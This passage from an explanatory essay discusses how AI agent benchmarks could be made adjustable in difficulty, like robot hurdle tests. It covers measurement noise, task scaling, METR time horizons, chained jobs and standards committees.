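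The measured limit is less exact than it looks. Suppose a robot always crosses a hurdle of 10 cm, and succeeds 95% of the time at 20 cm, 85% at 30 cm and 60% at 40 cm. Its true limit under an 80% target is 30 cm. But with one trial per setting under NIST's stopping rule, it has about a 57% chance of scoring 20 cm and a 38% chance of scoring 30 cm. A difference of one step between two robots may therefore be due to chance.

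### Can agent tasks be adjusted in the same way?

An adjustable test works only if each step up makes the task harder for every system without changing the skill the test measures. Raising a hurdle does this fairly well, but many obvious ways to make an agent's task harder do not.

Testers could hide the login fault in a program of 1,000 lines, then 10,000, then 100,000, but an agent that searches the files for the word "password" may find the right place in seconds at every size. Hiding the fault behind several layers of code would probably make the task harder, but it might test persistence with badly organised programs more than skill at repair.

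Size can also be a misleading measure of a test network's difficulty, because each added computer may offer another way in and could make the attack easier. Reducing the agent's starting access or adding active defenders should almost always make the attack harder. AISI's December test did not use defenders, so even its hardest network could be made harder by adding them. Human defenders would vary from day to day, so laboratories could more easily reproduce the test with a software defender, as long as its version stayed fixed.

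METR's time horizon, which rates agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, already works somewhat like a hurdle height. The scale has no fixed top, but it combines many different tasks rather than adjusting one. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Extending the scale also gets expensive, because people have to complete tasks that last for days or weeks, or estimate how long they would take.

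Chaining jobs together is another option when agents almost never fail at a single one. On 100 separate jobs, an agent with a 99% success rate and one with a 99.9% rate might each make at most one mistake. If the agents must complete 50 such jobs in a row, and the jobs are independent, the first succeeds in 61% of attempts and the second in 95%. The chain measures endurance, which robot testers also measure, but does not show whether either agent could do a harder job.

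To check whether their settings form a scale of difficulty, testers could run several agents on fresh tasks at, say, five settings, with enough repetitions to tell adjacent settings apart. If every agent's success rate falls as the setting rises, the settings probably work as a scale. If one agent does better at setting four than at setting three, those two settings may be separate tests, like ramp courses of different widths, and testers should report them separately.

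An adjustable test could also suit the slow pace of standards committees. ASTM's ramp standard fixes the rules for building a course and lets testers choose the width. A standard for agents could fix the procedure, the grading rule and the method for checking new settings, and maintainers could add harder settings every few months. The committee would need to vote again only when the rules changed.

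Some jobs, such as processing an ordinary refund, have no harder version. Once every agent can do such a job correctly, testers can still compare cost and time. If buyers also accept the cost, the test does not need to become harder. Buyers can keep using it as a minimum requirement, even though it no longer ranks the best agents.
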